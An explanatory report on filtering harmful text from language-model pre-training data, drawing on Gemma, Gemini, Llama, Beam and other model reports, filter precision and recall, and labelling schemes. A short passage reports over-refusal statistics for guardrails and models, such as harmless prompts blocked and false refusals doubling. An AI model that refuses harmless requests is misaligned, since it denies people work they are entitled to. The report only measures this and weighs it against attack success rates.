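# Filtering harmful text from pre-training data and its effect on later safety training

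## Pre-training, post-training and the place of a safety filter

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In pre-training, it learns to do this from trillions of words, mostly from the public web, which contains racist abuse, pornography and bomb-making instructions as well as recipes and encyclopaedia articles. Many developers therefore remove some of the harmful text before pre-training. In post-training, they train the model on far less text to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Developers disagree about whether filtering the pre-training text makes post-training easier.

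### From web crawl to assistant

The raw material is a web crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. To make the pre-training corpus, developers strip out menus and page code, discard much of what is left, and add other sources such as scientific papers and computer code. The size of the corpus is usually given in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the making of an open model at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The developers gathered a pool of more than 9 trillion tokens and drew a mix of about 6 trillion from it.

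In pre-training, the model repeats one exercise across the whole corpus. It receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "The boy ate the...", where the next word in the training text is "apple". The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real next token. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the penalty slightly. This procedure doesn't distinguish good text from bad, so training on racist forum threads makes the model better at continuing them.

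Pre-training produces a base model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's base model as having a rich understanding of language but not yet following instructions or behaving as people expect an assistant to. A base model may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from written examples of a request and a good answer. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) collected 27,540 of these examples for Meta's *Llama 2*, with annotators writing both the request and the answer. One example pairs a request for a poem about the first ten chemical elements with the poem, and another pairs a request for a brutal, foul-mouthed insult with a polite refusal.

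In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and training then steers the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If r_c is the score of the chosen answer and r_r that of the rejected one, the reward model's penalty is −log σ(r_c − r_r), where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Touvron and colleagues collected over 1.4 million comparisons and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, since the two aims sometimes conflict.

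Direct preference optimization (DPO), described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), uses the same kind of comparisons to adjust the assistant directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), DPO avoids a reward model because one is hard to train well and a poor one can badly damage the result.

Developers combine these methods freely. Meta used several rounds of SFT and DPO for Llama 3, while Ettinger and colleagues used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Their larger model spent about 47 days in pre-training and about 9 in post-training. A developer can redo post-training in days, but changing the corpus means repeating pre-training. The two stages are also not fully separate. Between the main run and post-training, Ettinger and colleagues added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens,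 which deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. A filter applied only to the first corpus would miss any harmful text added at this stage.

### Where the filter sits

A safety filter is a rule or classifier that removes text from the corpus for being harmful. It normally follows a safety policy, the developer's written list of the kinds of content its models should not produce. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) quotes Google's Gemini team as saying that its filtering removes "harmful content based on our policies".

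A safety filter is one step in a longer pipeline. *OLMo* (2024) lists the steps for the first Olmo model as language filtering, quality filtering, content filtering, de-duplication, mixing of sources and tokenization. Safety filtering belongs under content filtering. The order varies, and in *Dolma* (2024), the companion paper on the corpus, web pages go through a first round of de-duplication, then quality and content filters, then a second round that removes repeated paragraphs. Combining these filters also improved a small model's score on a general language test, so a developer can have reasons other than safety to clean a corpus.

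De-duplication removes copies, whatever they contain. Meta's team dropped lines that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents, and found that this removed some frequent high-quality text as well as cookie warnings. A quality filter tries to keep text that is well written or informative. One classifier that Meta tried for Llama 3 estimated whether a page was the kind Wikipedia would cite. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, the worst 40 per cent of pages by quality are removed and the best 5 per cent appear seven times. Such a filter might keep a fluent essay defending genocide, and would probably remove a garbled but harmless product listing.

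Some data is removed to protect privacy, so Touvron and colleagues left out sites known to hold a lot of information about private individuals. Benchmark answers are removed because a model trained on them may reproduce them without being able to work them out, which would make its test scores misleading.

Developers often combine filtering for safety with filtering for quality. Google's *Gemma* (2024) mentions heuristics and classifiers against "harmful or low-quality content" in a single phrase. Meta counted "dirty words" to catch adult websites, but listed that check among its measures against low-quality pages. The pipeline in *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, has separate stages for toxicity and quality, which makes it easier to see what each one does. When a developer merges the two, it is hard to tell from the total amount of text removed how much was removed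 for safety. Developers also filter their post-training examples, which are a separate and much smaller body of text. In *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google reports removing examples with unsafe or toxic model answers.

"Safety filter" is also a common name for a program that checks the messages going into a finished model and the answers coming out. "Guardrail" is a less confusing name for it. One example is Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta released with Llama 3 to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that Google ran all its safety tests "without safety filters". This must mean guardrails, because nobody can switch off a corpus filter once the model has learned from the corpus.

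Guardrails are much more flexible. Developers can turn Llama Guard 3 on for some kinds of harm and off for others. But anyone who has the model can also leave the safety layer off, as *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) pointed out. The paper also argues for cleaning the pre-training data in particular. If developers clean only the fine-tuning data, the model has already learned offensive language in pre-training and can still use it.

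### Measuring a filter and measuring a model

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, usually by giving each item a score, often between 0 and 1. A filter then removes documents whose scores reach a threshold set by the developer. Touvron and colleagues ran a toxicity classifier on a tenth of their corpus, scoring each document by the average score of its lines. About 0.2 per cent of documents scored 0.5 or more. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have removed these documents, but the team chose to keep them.

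Suppose that 100 documents in a corpus of 10,000 are harmful, and that a filter removes 120 documents, 80 of them harmful.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of removed documents that really were harmful | 80 of 120, or 67% |
| Recall | Share of harmful documents that the filter removes | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless documents that the filter removes by mistake | 40 of 9,900, or 0.4% |

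A third of what this filter removes is harmless, even though its false positive rate is only 0.4 per cent, because harmful text is rare in the data. Precision depends on how common harmful text is, so published figures are hard to carry over from one setting to another. On English responses, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.947, a recall of 0.931 and a false positive rate of 0.040, which implies that more than four in ten of the test responses were harmful. With the same recall and false positive rate on the 10,000 documents above, it would remove 93 harmful documents and 396 harmless ones, a precision of 19 per cent.

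One measure of the model is its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests it complies with. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a small study, the unprotected model answered 349 of 520 harmful requests, an attack success rate of 67 per cent. The Jev guardrail stopped 517 of the 520 requests before they reached the model.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request because it looks harmful. Meta gives the example of someone asking how to "steal the spotlight" from a best friend. In the Jev study, the unprotected model had three recorded refusals on a set of harmless prompts, one of them recorded in error because a program that searched for refusal phrases misread an ordinary answer about pineapples joining political parties. Jev blocked 24 prompts from the same set. Over-refusal and attack success rate should be read together, since a model that refuses everything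 has an attack success rate of zero. Meta reports a similar pair, the violation rate and the false refusal rate. Adding Llama Guard 3 to Llama 3 cut violations in English by 86 per cent and roughly doubled false refusals.

Precision and recall measure how accurately a filter removes harmful text from the corpus. They don't predict how the model will behave, and a filter that scores very well on both could still leave the attack success rate unchanged.

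### What a filter may be looking for

Several kinds of text count as harmful, and they need different detectors. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering by web address, by word list and by classifier.

Offensive language is the most familiar target of safety filters. Researchers call it toxicity, meaning rude, hateful or abusive language, and usually measure it with an automatic classifier. Much of it is explicit, such as slurs and threats, so even a word list can catch some of it, but a word list cannot distinguish an insult from a news report that quotes one.

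Developers can often identify most illegal or sexual material by its web address. Meta removed whole domains known for adult content before training Llama 3. Developers have to keep child sexual abuse material out of the training data whatever its effect on the model, because possessing it is a crime in most countries.

Dangerous knowledge is technical information that could help someone cause serious harm. Tone doesn't help identify it, since a paper on how a virus spreads between mammals may be polite, well edited and high on any quality score. Testing a model for such knowledge is also harder than testing it for toxicity, because a toxicity score doesn't measure whether the model helps someone plan an attack. To test this, Meta's team gave pairs of people six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with Llama 3 as well. Experts graded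 the plans, and the team found no significant advantage from using the model.

A developer's safety policy can cover several kinds of harmful content. Gemma 4's policy lists hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, child sexual abuse material and "dangerous content", which includes instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm. A filter on the pre-training corpus may cover much less than the policy does. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for duplicates, sexual or other "not safe for work" content and personal data, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work.

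The effect of filtering on later safety training probably depends on what kind of text is removed. A model trained on little abusive text can still assemble an insult from ordinary words, but a model trained on nothing about making nerve agents has less knowledge to draw on, however willing it is to answer. Evidence from filtering one kind of text may therefore be a poor guide to filtering another.

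Removing harmful text from the pre-training corpus may make later safety training easier or harder. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes filtering the corpus to make harmful output less likely, both from the base model and after fine-tuning. Touvron and colleagues left toxic text in, and report that models trained on less aggressively filtered corpora needed fewer examples in safety training.

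## What the Gemma, Gemini, Llama and other model reports say

Developers describe their safety filters mainly in technical reports, which explain how they built a model, and in system cards, which cover its risks and the tests they ran. They choose what to include in both, but European law now also requires them to publish a summary of their training data. Most of these documents describe the filter in one or two sentences, so a change of wording from one model to the next is often the only evidence outsiders have that the filter changed.

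### Four generations of Gemma

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Google has published reports on all four generations, and their passages on filtering are similar enough to compare line by line.

The first report, *Gemma*, gives the fullest account of the method. Google filtered the corpus "to reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances" and to remove certain personal information and other sensitive data. It used model-based classifiers and heuristics, which are hand-written rules such as dropping any page with several words from a list of slurs. Google doesn't say which rules or classifiers it used.

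For *Gemma 2*, Google used "the same data filtering techniques as Gemma 1" on a larger corpus, with 13 trillion tokens for the biggest model compared with 6 trillion before. According to the safety section, Google undertook "considerable safety filtering of our pre-training data" to make harmful content less likely from both its "pre-trained and fine-tuned checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Google therefore expected the filtering to make a difference even after post-training.

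That is weaker than the claim that filtering makes post-training easier, though close to it, because a filter could reduce harmful output from the finished model without saving any work in post-training. Google also presents the effect as the filter's purpose and reports no measurement of it. Google says in the next sentence that it also used SFT and RLHF to steer the fine-tuned models away from undesirable behaviour, so the finished models reflect both the filtering and this later training.

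Outsiders can't easily see a filter's effect in Google's own test scores. Google used the same filtering techniques for Gemma 1.1 and Gemma 2, but the smallest model's average toxicity rose from 7.0 to 8.2 on RealToxicity, which tests how models continue sentence openings taken from the web. It rose from 29.6 to 48.3 on ToxiGen, a test built around hateful statements about minority groups. Human raters, however, found that Gemma 2 broke Google's safety policies significantly less often overall, particularly on child safety. Google also changed the corpus, the architecture and the post-training between the two generations, and any of these changes could explain either result.

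*Gemma 3 Technical Report* repeats the sentence about considerable safety filtering word for word. By then, Google was training every Gemma model by distillation, in which a model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to possible next tokens. The filter controls which passages the new model sees, but the probabilities come from the teacher. Google doesn't identify the pre-training teacher or describe the text it learned from. If that text was less heavily filtered, some of what the teacher learned from it could pass to the new model.

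*Gemma 4 Technical Report* no longer includes that sentence. Its pre-training section mentions unsafe utterances in only one sentence, as one of three reasons for filtering. The other two are removing benchmark answers and preventing "recitation", the word-for-word reproduction of training text. The safety section mentions "careful input data pre-processing and scrutiny", but describes filtering out only personal information and other sensitive data.

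Google's description of its filter is shorter for Gemma 4 than it was in 2024, but that doesn't show that Google filtered less. Google describes the pre-training as similar to Gemma 3's, and the filters may well have carried over unchanged. It also reports major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, but doesn't attribute them to any particular measure.

### From six policy categories to five

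The list of content forbidden by Google's policies changed at the same time, from the six categories shared by Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 to five for Gemma 4.

| Kind of content | Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse and exploitation | Listed | Listed |
| Hate speech | One category together with harassment | Separate category, with dehumanising members of protected groups as the example |
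| Harassment | One category together with hate speech | Separate category, with encouraging violence against people as the example |
| Dangerous content | "Dangerous or malicious content", including promoting self-harm or instructing in harmful activities | "Dangerous content", including promoting suicide or instructing in activities that could cause real-world harm |
| Sexually explicit content | Listed | Listed |
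| Personal information that can lead to harm | Listed, with Social Security numbers as the example | Not listed |
| Medical advice contrary to scientific or medical consensus | Listed | Not listed |

Google split one category in two and dropped two others, personal information and medical advice, without explaining why. It still removed some personal information from Gemma 4's training data. Bad medical advice is harder for a classifier to recognise than pornography, because the judgement depends on the medical consensus, and a page that quotes a quack remedy to debunk it contains much the same words as a page that sells one. A rule against bad medical advice is easier to apply to a model's answers than to trillions of tokens of web text.

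Google presents all these categories as policies for its fine-tuned models and never states in the Gemma reports that the corpus filter covers them too.

### A summary required by law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models*, dated 31 July 2026, covers the Gemma 4 family. The template has a field headed "Removal of illegal content", one of the few places where a developer has to write about filtering.

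Google answers that its data processing included safety filtering, and that the process "may involve" filtering irrelevant or harmful content. Its three examples are pornographic content, violent content, and content that breaks laws on child sexual abuse material. "May involve" is weak wording for a form about measures already taken. The examples also don't match Gemma 4's policy, which has no separate category for violence but does cover hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions, all missing from the summary. Google introduces the examples with "including", so the filter may cover more.

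In the field for illegal content, Google describes its general safety filter. Much of what that filter might remove, such as adult pornography or a description of a battle, is legal in most of Europe, so readers can't tell which removals the law required and which Google chose to make.

The summary is more informative about where the text came from. Besides web pages, Google lists text generated by its Gemini 3 models and user data from its products, such as chats with the Gemini app. Private chats can contain abuse too, so a filter designed for web pages would not be enough. The template also has a section for the most relevant domains the developer crawled, but Google names none and writes only that they include public websites in the educational, government, legal and research sectors. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a particular forum or adult site was in the corpus.

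### Gemini

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the larger, closed models from which Gemma descends, describes two kinds of corpus filter. The quality filters use heuristic rules and model-based classifiers. The safety filter removes harmful content "based on our policies", but Google does not explain how it identifies that content.

Google's policies cover child sexual abuse and exploitation, hate speech, harassment, dangerous content such as guidance on making weapons, and malicious content. Google wrote them to steer development and to "define the categories against which we measure launch readiness". They are therefore mainly a standard for judging a finished model, though Google also applied them to the corpus. They come with guidelines that would make little sense as a corpus filter, for example that the model should give neutral answers grounded in consensus facts.

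In one of Google's examples, a user asked for help with a web page stating that the Earth is flat. An earlier version of Bard, Google's previous chatbot, wrote the page. Gemini called the request ethically questionable, pointed to the scientific evidence and suggested labelling the page clearly if it was satire. Removing flat-Earth websites from the training data would not by itself have produced Gemini's answer, and a model that had not seen the theory in training might have been less able to give it.

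Google filtered training data for high-risk content before every training stage, but says it mitigated safety risks "mostly through post-training". It listed about 20 types of harm, wrote or generated requests likely to provoke each one, and trained the model on safe and helpful answers to them. It also found that text-only safety examples were ineffective against harmful requests that combined text and images. Although Google had already filtered dangerous images out of the training data, it still had to build a separate set of safety examples with images. Filtering did not make this part of post-training unnecessary here, and without an unfiltered model for comparison, nobody can tell whether it made that part smaller.

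In the dataset section of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google describes its new filtering and de-duplication methods as improvements in data quality. For safety, it filtered the corpus for the content that its policies treat most strictly and also used conditional training, which keeps harmful text in the corpus but tags it. Google's 2023 wording was broader and referred to its policies in general. The change suggests that Google had come to see removal as suitable for the worst material and other methods as better for the rest.

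Gemini 2.5 broke Google's content policies less often than Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 for most kinds of input. Google describes this trend without giving violation rates because it keeps updating the test requests, which makes strict comparison between model families difficult.

### Meta's filters on whole websites

Meta is more specific about Llama 3. According to its 2024 report, it removed data from websites likely to contain unsafe content or a lot of personal information, domains ranked as harmful under Meta's safety standards, and domains known for adult content. Filtering whole sites this way takes little compute, because one decision can cover millions of pages and no classifier has to analyze the text.

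Filtering by domain is also imprecise, since it would keep a racist thread on a mainstream discussion site and remove a sensible article about contraception on a site that mostly hosts pornography. Domain lists also go out of date as new sites appear, so Meta counted "dirty words" to find adult websites that its lists had missed. Counting can keep a novel with a few obscenities and still remove a page with hundreds, whereas a ban on single words would remove both. Meta doesn't publish the word list or the count at which it removed a site.

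Neither measure would reliably remove abuse or dangerous instructions from ordinary websites. Meta's long safety section adds little on the subject. Its discussion of pre-training covers filters for websites with personal information and tests of how much training text the model repeats, while its experiments cover fine-tuning and guardrails. Meta doesn't compare Llama 3 with a version trained on an unfiltered corpus.

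Meta's description of its filtering became shorter with Llama 4, released in April 2025. The announcement mentions data filtering alongside other data mitigations during pre-training, but does not list what the filtering targeted.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (2023) is unusually precise about what the company filtered from the pre-training data. OpenAI wanted to reduce the amount of inappropriate erotic text, and used a word list and its own classifiers to find documents that were very likely to contain it. The card describes no such filtering for hate speech or violence, which OpenAI dealt with mainly in post-training. For gpt-oss, its open-weight models of 2025, OpenAI reports filtering harmful content more generally, with particular attention to hazardous biological knowledge.

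Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) is much vaguer. It lists de-duplication and classification among the company's data-cleaning methods, but classification could mean filtering out child abuse material, spam or both.

The Chinese company DeepSeek filtered out a different kind of material. Its report on DeepSeek-V2 (2024), an open-weight model, describes removing "contentious" content to reduce bias from particular regional cultures. DeepSeek also reports a likely downside of its filter, which developers rarely do. The model did slightly worse on tests closely tied to a regional culture, such as a set of questions about morality that mainly reflects American values. Filtering is a plausible but untested explanation, because DeepSeek compared the model with competitors and not with an unfiltered version of itself.

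### A survey of 55 reports

Marco Antonio Stranisci and Christian Hardmeier studied this question more systematically in *What Are They Filtering Out?*. They collected reports on models from six public leaderboards, including older language tests, a popular chatbot ranking and two model safety rankings, and added papers cited in those reports. They searched each document for words such as "filter", "toxic", "bias" and "hate", and found eight filtering strategies in the 55 reports.

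| Strategy | How it works | Examples in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Use only text from trusted collections such as Wikipedia and books | BERT, RoBERTa, ERNIE 3.0 |
| Document seeding | Select web pages by an outside signal, such as at least three upvotes for a link on Reddit | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality-based | Remove pages that differ too much from a high-quality reference collection | GPT-3, Gopher, GLaM |
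| Toxicity classifier | Remove text that a trained classifier identifies as toxic | Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Yi-Lightning |
| Rule-based | Remove text that matches a word list or another fixed rule | T5, Falcon, Gemma |
| URL blacklist | Remove pages from listed websites | Falcon |
| Human in the loop | Involve people in choosing sources or labelling text | LaMDA, BLOOM, Phi-3.5 |
| Safety policy | Rely on the developer's own assessment of what is harmful | Gemini, EXAONE 3.5, RedPajama-INCITE, Llama 3 |

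Stranisci and Hardmeier define filtering for harm broadly. Google trained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia and books without checking for harmful content, and Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that this is selection, not filtering. A quality filter may remove a lot of abuse, but only because abusive pages tend to be badly written. The toxicity classifier, the rules and the URL blacklist most clearly remove text because it is harmful.

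The last row also mixes two questions, because a developer needs both a safety policy to define what to remove and a method, such as a classifier or a word list, to find it. Gemini is in the policy row because Google named its standard in the dataset section but not its method. Gemma is in two other rows because Google named the methods it used for that model. The training data for the two models may have gone through very similar filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier also write that Google used Perspective API, a public service that scores text for toxicity, during Gemini's training, although Google names no tool in its account of the pre-training filter.

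The survey's entry for Llama 3 looks like a mistake. According to the survey, Meta detected toxic content without removing it and later used the information to carry out its safety policy. Meta's own report describes removing whole domains, which the survey doesn't mention. The survey's description fits Llama 2 much better, since the Llama 2 team measured toxicity in the corpus and chose to leave the toxic documents in. The entry is still partly right, because Meta's domain filters would have left toxic pages from ordinary websites in Llama 3's corpus.

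The survey also lists ten models whose reports mention no strategy: Alpaca, Claude, GPT-4, Zephyr, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2, Jamba, Mixtral, Nova and Reka. GPT-4 doesn't belong there, because OpenAI has described filtering erotic text. The survey may also have missed filters for the others. It usually includes only the latest model of a family, so a developer that described its filter only in an earlier report could appear to have none. DeepSeek, for example, described its filter for contentious content in the report on V2, but the survey includes only V3. A developer may also use a filter without publishing anything about it.

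The finding about openness is more secure. Stranisci and Hardmeier checked whether each model's developer had released the filtering method and the data, and found that most had not released the scripts needed to repeat the filtering. By their account, the makers of the earliest models paid little attention to harmful text. A second group filtered it and published the results. For example, C4, the web corpus behind Google's T5 model, was released in both filtered and unfiltered versions. Most developers of recent models don't release their scripts and results, though exceptions include Dolma and RedPajama.

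The authors attribute the period of openness to a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender and colleagues. That can't be the whole explanation, because C4 appeared before the critique. As evidence of the decline in openness, they cite reports that follow the standard templates for documenting data and models but contain only "very generic descriptions" of the filtering. Their example is the paragraph on heuristics and classifiers in the first Gemma report. None of the three Gemma reports Google has published since then describes the method in as much detail.

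### Figures for quality filters but not for safety filters

*Beam Model Technical Report*, on Reflection AI's first open-weight model, shows that at least one developer closely measures other kinds of filter. Developers may still not measure their harmful-text filters closely, which could be one reason for the missing detail.

Reflection gives figures for the filters that clean up scanned documents. Its detector for blank pages has a precision of 98.2 per cent and a recall of 96.5 per cent. Its detector for pages on which the text-recognition model repeated itself has a precision of 89.5 per cent and a recall of 92 per cent. Each detector wrongly removes 0.06 per cent of clean pages.

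The company also reports that it began with about 101 trillion tokens of general English web text. Removing near-duplicates left 47 trillion, hand-written rules reduced that to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier reduced it to 6.7 trillion, about one-fifteenth of the original.

Reflection describes the safety filter in a single paragraph and specifies only one kind of harmful content, "not safe for work" material. It doesn't give a threshold, an error rate or the amount removed.

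According to an appendix, Reflection recorded how many words or phrases from a blocked list each web page contained, and whether the page's domain was on UT1, a public blocklist that sorts websites into categories. The safety filter may have used these signals, which look like the word counts and domain lists that Meta used for Llama 3. But Reflection lists them among several dozen signals for selecting pages, and doesn't say how much weight they had in the filter.

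The missing figures matter because a filter can remove far more good text than its designers expect. Reflection tested a widely used set of quality rules and found that, at their usual thresholds, they would have removed between 80 and 88 per cent of the tokens in its selected web pages on science, code and mathematics, about 1.8 trillion tokens in total. It built separate filters for technical text. A safety filter could do similar damage to medical or legal pages, which often discuss sex, violence and drugs. Without published figures, outsiders can't tell whether it did.

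None of these developers reports training the same model with and without its safety filter and then putting both versions through the same post-training. The method is familiar to them. Before Reflection accepted any change to its pre-training recipe, including a change in the data, it trained a series of small models with the change and compared them with a baseline. It expressed the result as compute efficiency:

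compute efficiency = C_base(L) / C

Here C is the computing power used to train the changed model, L is the loss it reached (its average error in predicting the next token) and C_base(L) is the computing power the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. A value above 1 is an improvement, and Reflection treated differences of less than 5 per cent as noise. Reflection's own quality classifier scored 1.35 against a widely used public one.

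A developer could run the same test on a safety filter, but it would show only how the filter affects compute efficiency, which measures how well a model predicts text. To find out whether filtering helps post-training, the developer would have to give the filtered and unfiltered models identical safety training and compare their attack success rates and over-refusal rates.

Reflection ran a similar experiment on model size. It gave the same safety training to models with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters. The larger one refused 48.7 per cent fewer harmless requests, though it was also slightly worse at refusing harmful ones. Testing the filter this way would require pre-training a second base model. Pre-training Beam took nearly four weeks on 6,144 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. That is a good reason not to run the test at full size, but it applies much less to the small models Reflection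 was already training.

The developers of Dolma, a corpus for open research models, tested their filters on a small model, published the filters with the corpus, and checked how their toxicity classifier treated different dialects of English.

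## How a written policy becomes a classifier

*Dolma* trained its toxicity filters on comments that people had already labelled. A developer who starts from a written policy must also adapt it, because policies such as Google's describe what a model may write, while a filter has to sort documents that people wrote for other purposes. A rule against giving instructions for making weapons makes sense for an assistant, which responds to requests. It is harder to apply to a web page, which answers no request and whose author may be a novelist, a prosecutor or a safety inspector.

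*Paved with True Intents* (2026), a paper on safety classifiers, includes a typical list of harms. A large model receives the list in its instructions and classifies a user's prompt as harmful or not. The entries for hate speech and sexual content would also work for web pages, but the entry for mental health crises and over-reliance is much harder to apply to them, because over-reliance happens between a user and an assistant.

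Classifiers built for conversations can also do badly on web pages. Llama Guard 3 flagged 93 per cent of the harmful responses in Meta's English test. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran it on educational web pages, where it flagged only 26 per cent of those that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had scored as at least moderately unsafe. Part of the gap comes from their broader definition, which counts even a brief mention of weapons or crime as moderately unsafe. A developer who used a chatbot guardrail to enforce a broader policy on a corpus would likewise miss text that the policy covers.

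### Five documents that are hard to label

Maini and colleagues reproduce a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption describes the bodies of the three Black victims and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs. A museum might publish the same caption, which documents a racist murder without approving of it or condemning it. Almost everything else on the page is an invitation to leave a comment, so a classifier has only a few dozen words to work with, most of them about a killing.

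Philosophers distinguish using a phrase from mentioning it. A court report, for example, may quote a threat because its wording is evidence. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies this distinction to online moderation. Counterspeech argues against hate and often quotes it. The paper cites earlier work in which a classifier flagged a comment whose writer said they had deleted an insult.

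Quotation doesn't explain every high score, though. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) examined counterspeech in replies to newcomers in online hate groups. The average toxicity scores barely changed when the researchers removed the quoted passages and replaced common slurs with the word "person", probably because some of the counterspeech was itself rude.

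A sex-education leaflet shares much of its vocabulary with pornography. Maini and colleagues score non-graphic sexual content as moderately unsafe, the same as a prejudiced remark about a social group. A developer who wants a model to answer teenagers' questions about contraception may well want to keep the leaflet and remove the remark.

In a crime novel, a murderer may narrate a chapter and enjoy the killing. Taken alone, the chapter could look like praise of violence. Only the rest of the book, or the word "novel" on the cover, shows that it is fiction, and both may be missing from the input of a classifier that processes a few hundred words at a time.

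A research dataset on hate speech may be the hardest case, because it consists of abusive comments, each with a label. Maini and colleagues trained a classifier on 3,000 toxic examples from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Jigsaw, a public collection of labelled comments. The classifier would probably flag a copy of either dataset if one appeared in the corpus. This suits a developer who wants a model that has seen little abuse, but not one who wants the model to learn to recognise it.

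### Text about harm and harmful text

A yes-or-no label puts the lynching postcard and a racist manifesto in the same class. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) instead uses three labels and applies them separately to five kinds of harm. Safe pages have nothing to do with a given harm, topical pages discuss it, and toxic pages promote it or help someone do it.

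| Harm | Example of a topical page | Example of toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | Britannica's history of riots and protests in the United States | Endorsement of terrorism |
| Ideological harm | A BBC article on why some people believe the Earth is flat | Malicious health disinformation |
| Sexual content | A university's page on how pornography affects relationships | Graphic material about sexual exploitation |
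| Illegal activities | IBM's introduction to ethical hacking | A guide to buying drugs on the dark web |
| Self-inflicted harm | Resources for suicide prevention | A guide to vomiting quickly and quietly |

The postcard, the court report and the leaflet all fit the topical label. The novel's label is less clear, because the descriptions of topical text cover journalism, teaching, medicine and campaigning but not fiction.

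Some of the team's own examples are debatable. One example of toxic ideological harm is a Reddit thread whose title is a rude question about conservatives. From the title, it looks more like ordinary partisan abuse than disinformation or radicalisation. Another example, labelled topical, says that a German doctor found that microwaves alter DNA and can lead to cancer. Attributing the claim to a doctor makes it look like neutral reporting, but it could still misinform a reader.

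To apply the labels, the team wrote a prompt for GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, with guidelines, worked examples and an instruction to reason before answering. They tested it on pages labelled by people. To build the test set, they ran a broader prompt over a million random pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and kept about 50,000 that had any connection to one of the harms. Two specialists with written guidelines then independently labelled 491 pages chosen to cover all the categories, along with some unrelated pages, and discussed the ones they disagreed on. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

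On these pages, the prompt identified toxic text with a precision of 87 per cent and a recall of 79 per cent. Perspective API, the public toxicity scorer, had a similar precision of 80 per cent but a recall of only 51 per cent. The comparison probably overstates the prompt's advantage, because the team repeatedly revised the prompt to improve its results on the same set. Some categories were also very small. Only 12 pages were toxic for self-harm, so a recall of 83 per cent means the prompt found 10 of them.

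The prompt's recall was lowest for ideological harm (57 per cent) and hate (61 per cent). Mendu and colleagues attribute the errors on hate and violence to "reporting" pages, which describe a hateful statement or violent incident without endorsing it. The court report is such a page, so the third label reduces the difficulty but does not remove it.

The same prompt worked much worse with other models. Its recall was 55 per cent with Gemini 2 Flash, 23 per cent with the largest Gemma 2 and 3 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. The labels depend on the model as well as the written definition, so a developer who changes the labelling model has to test the prompt again.

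Mendu and colleagues also built a benchmark, HAVOC, from the openings of 10,376 passages. They asked six base models to continue each opening and labelled the results with their prompt. About 27 per cent of the results were toxic, rising to 76 per cent when the opening was toxic. The 76 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the team labelled the opening and continuation together, so a toxic opening could make the whole passage toxic even if the continuation was harmless. When the opening wasn't toxic, the rate was 12 per cent, about twice the rate on RealToxicityPrompts, an older test of the same kind. The team hadn't yet trained a model on filtered text, so the benchmark doesn't show whether removing toxic pages and keeping topical ones produces a better model.

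Keeping all text labelled topical can leave dangerous knowledge in the training data. A sober virology paper is topical at most, but it may be what a developer most wants to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, therefore filter text by dual-use topic (one with both peaceful and harmful uses), and Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, train a classifier to find harmful information about weapons of mass destruction.

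### Cheap filters and expensive ones

A developer with billions of documents can't send them all to GPT-4o, so most filters use much less information.

The filters that need the least computation use only a page's address. For Reddit, the Dolma team excluded 26,123 subreddits (discussion boards within the site) that were banned or "not safe for work". The list included any subreddit where more than 10 per cent of the posts had an adult tag. On a board just over that limit, almost nine in ten of the removed posts had no such tag. The team also dropped individual posts that users had marked "over 18". This method is more precise, but few websites offer such labels.

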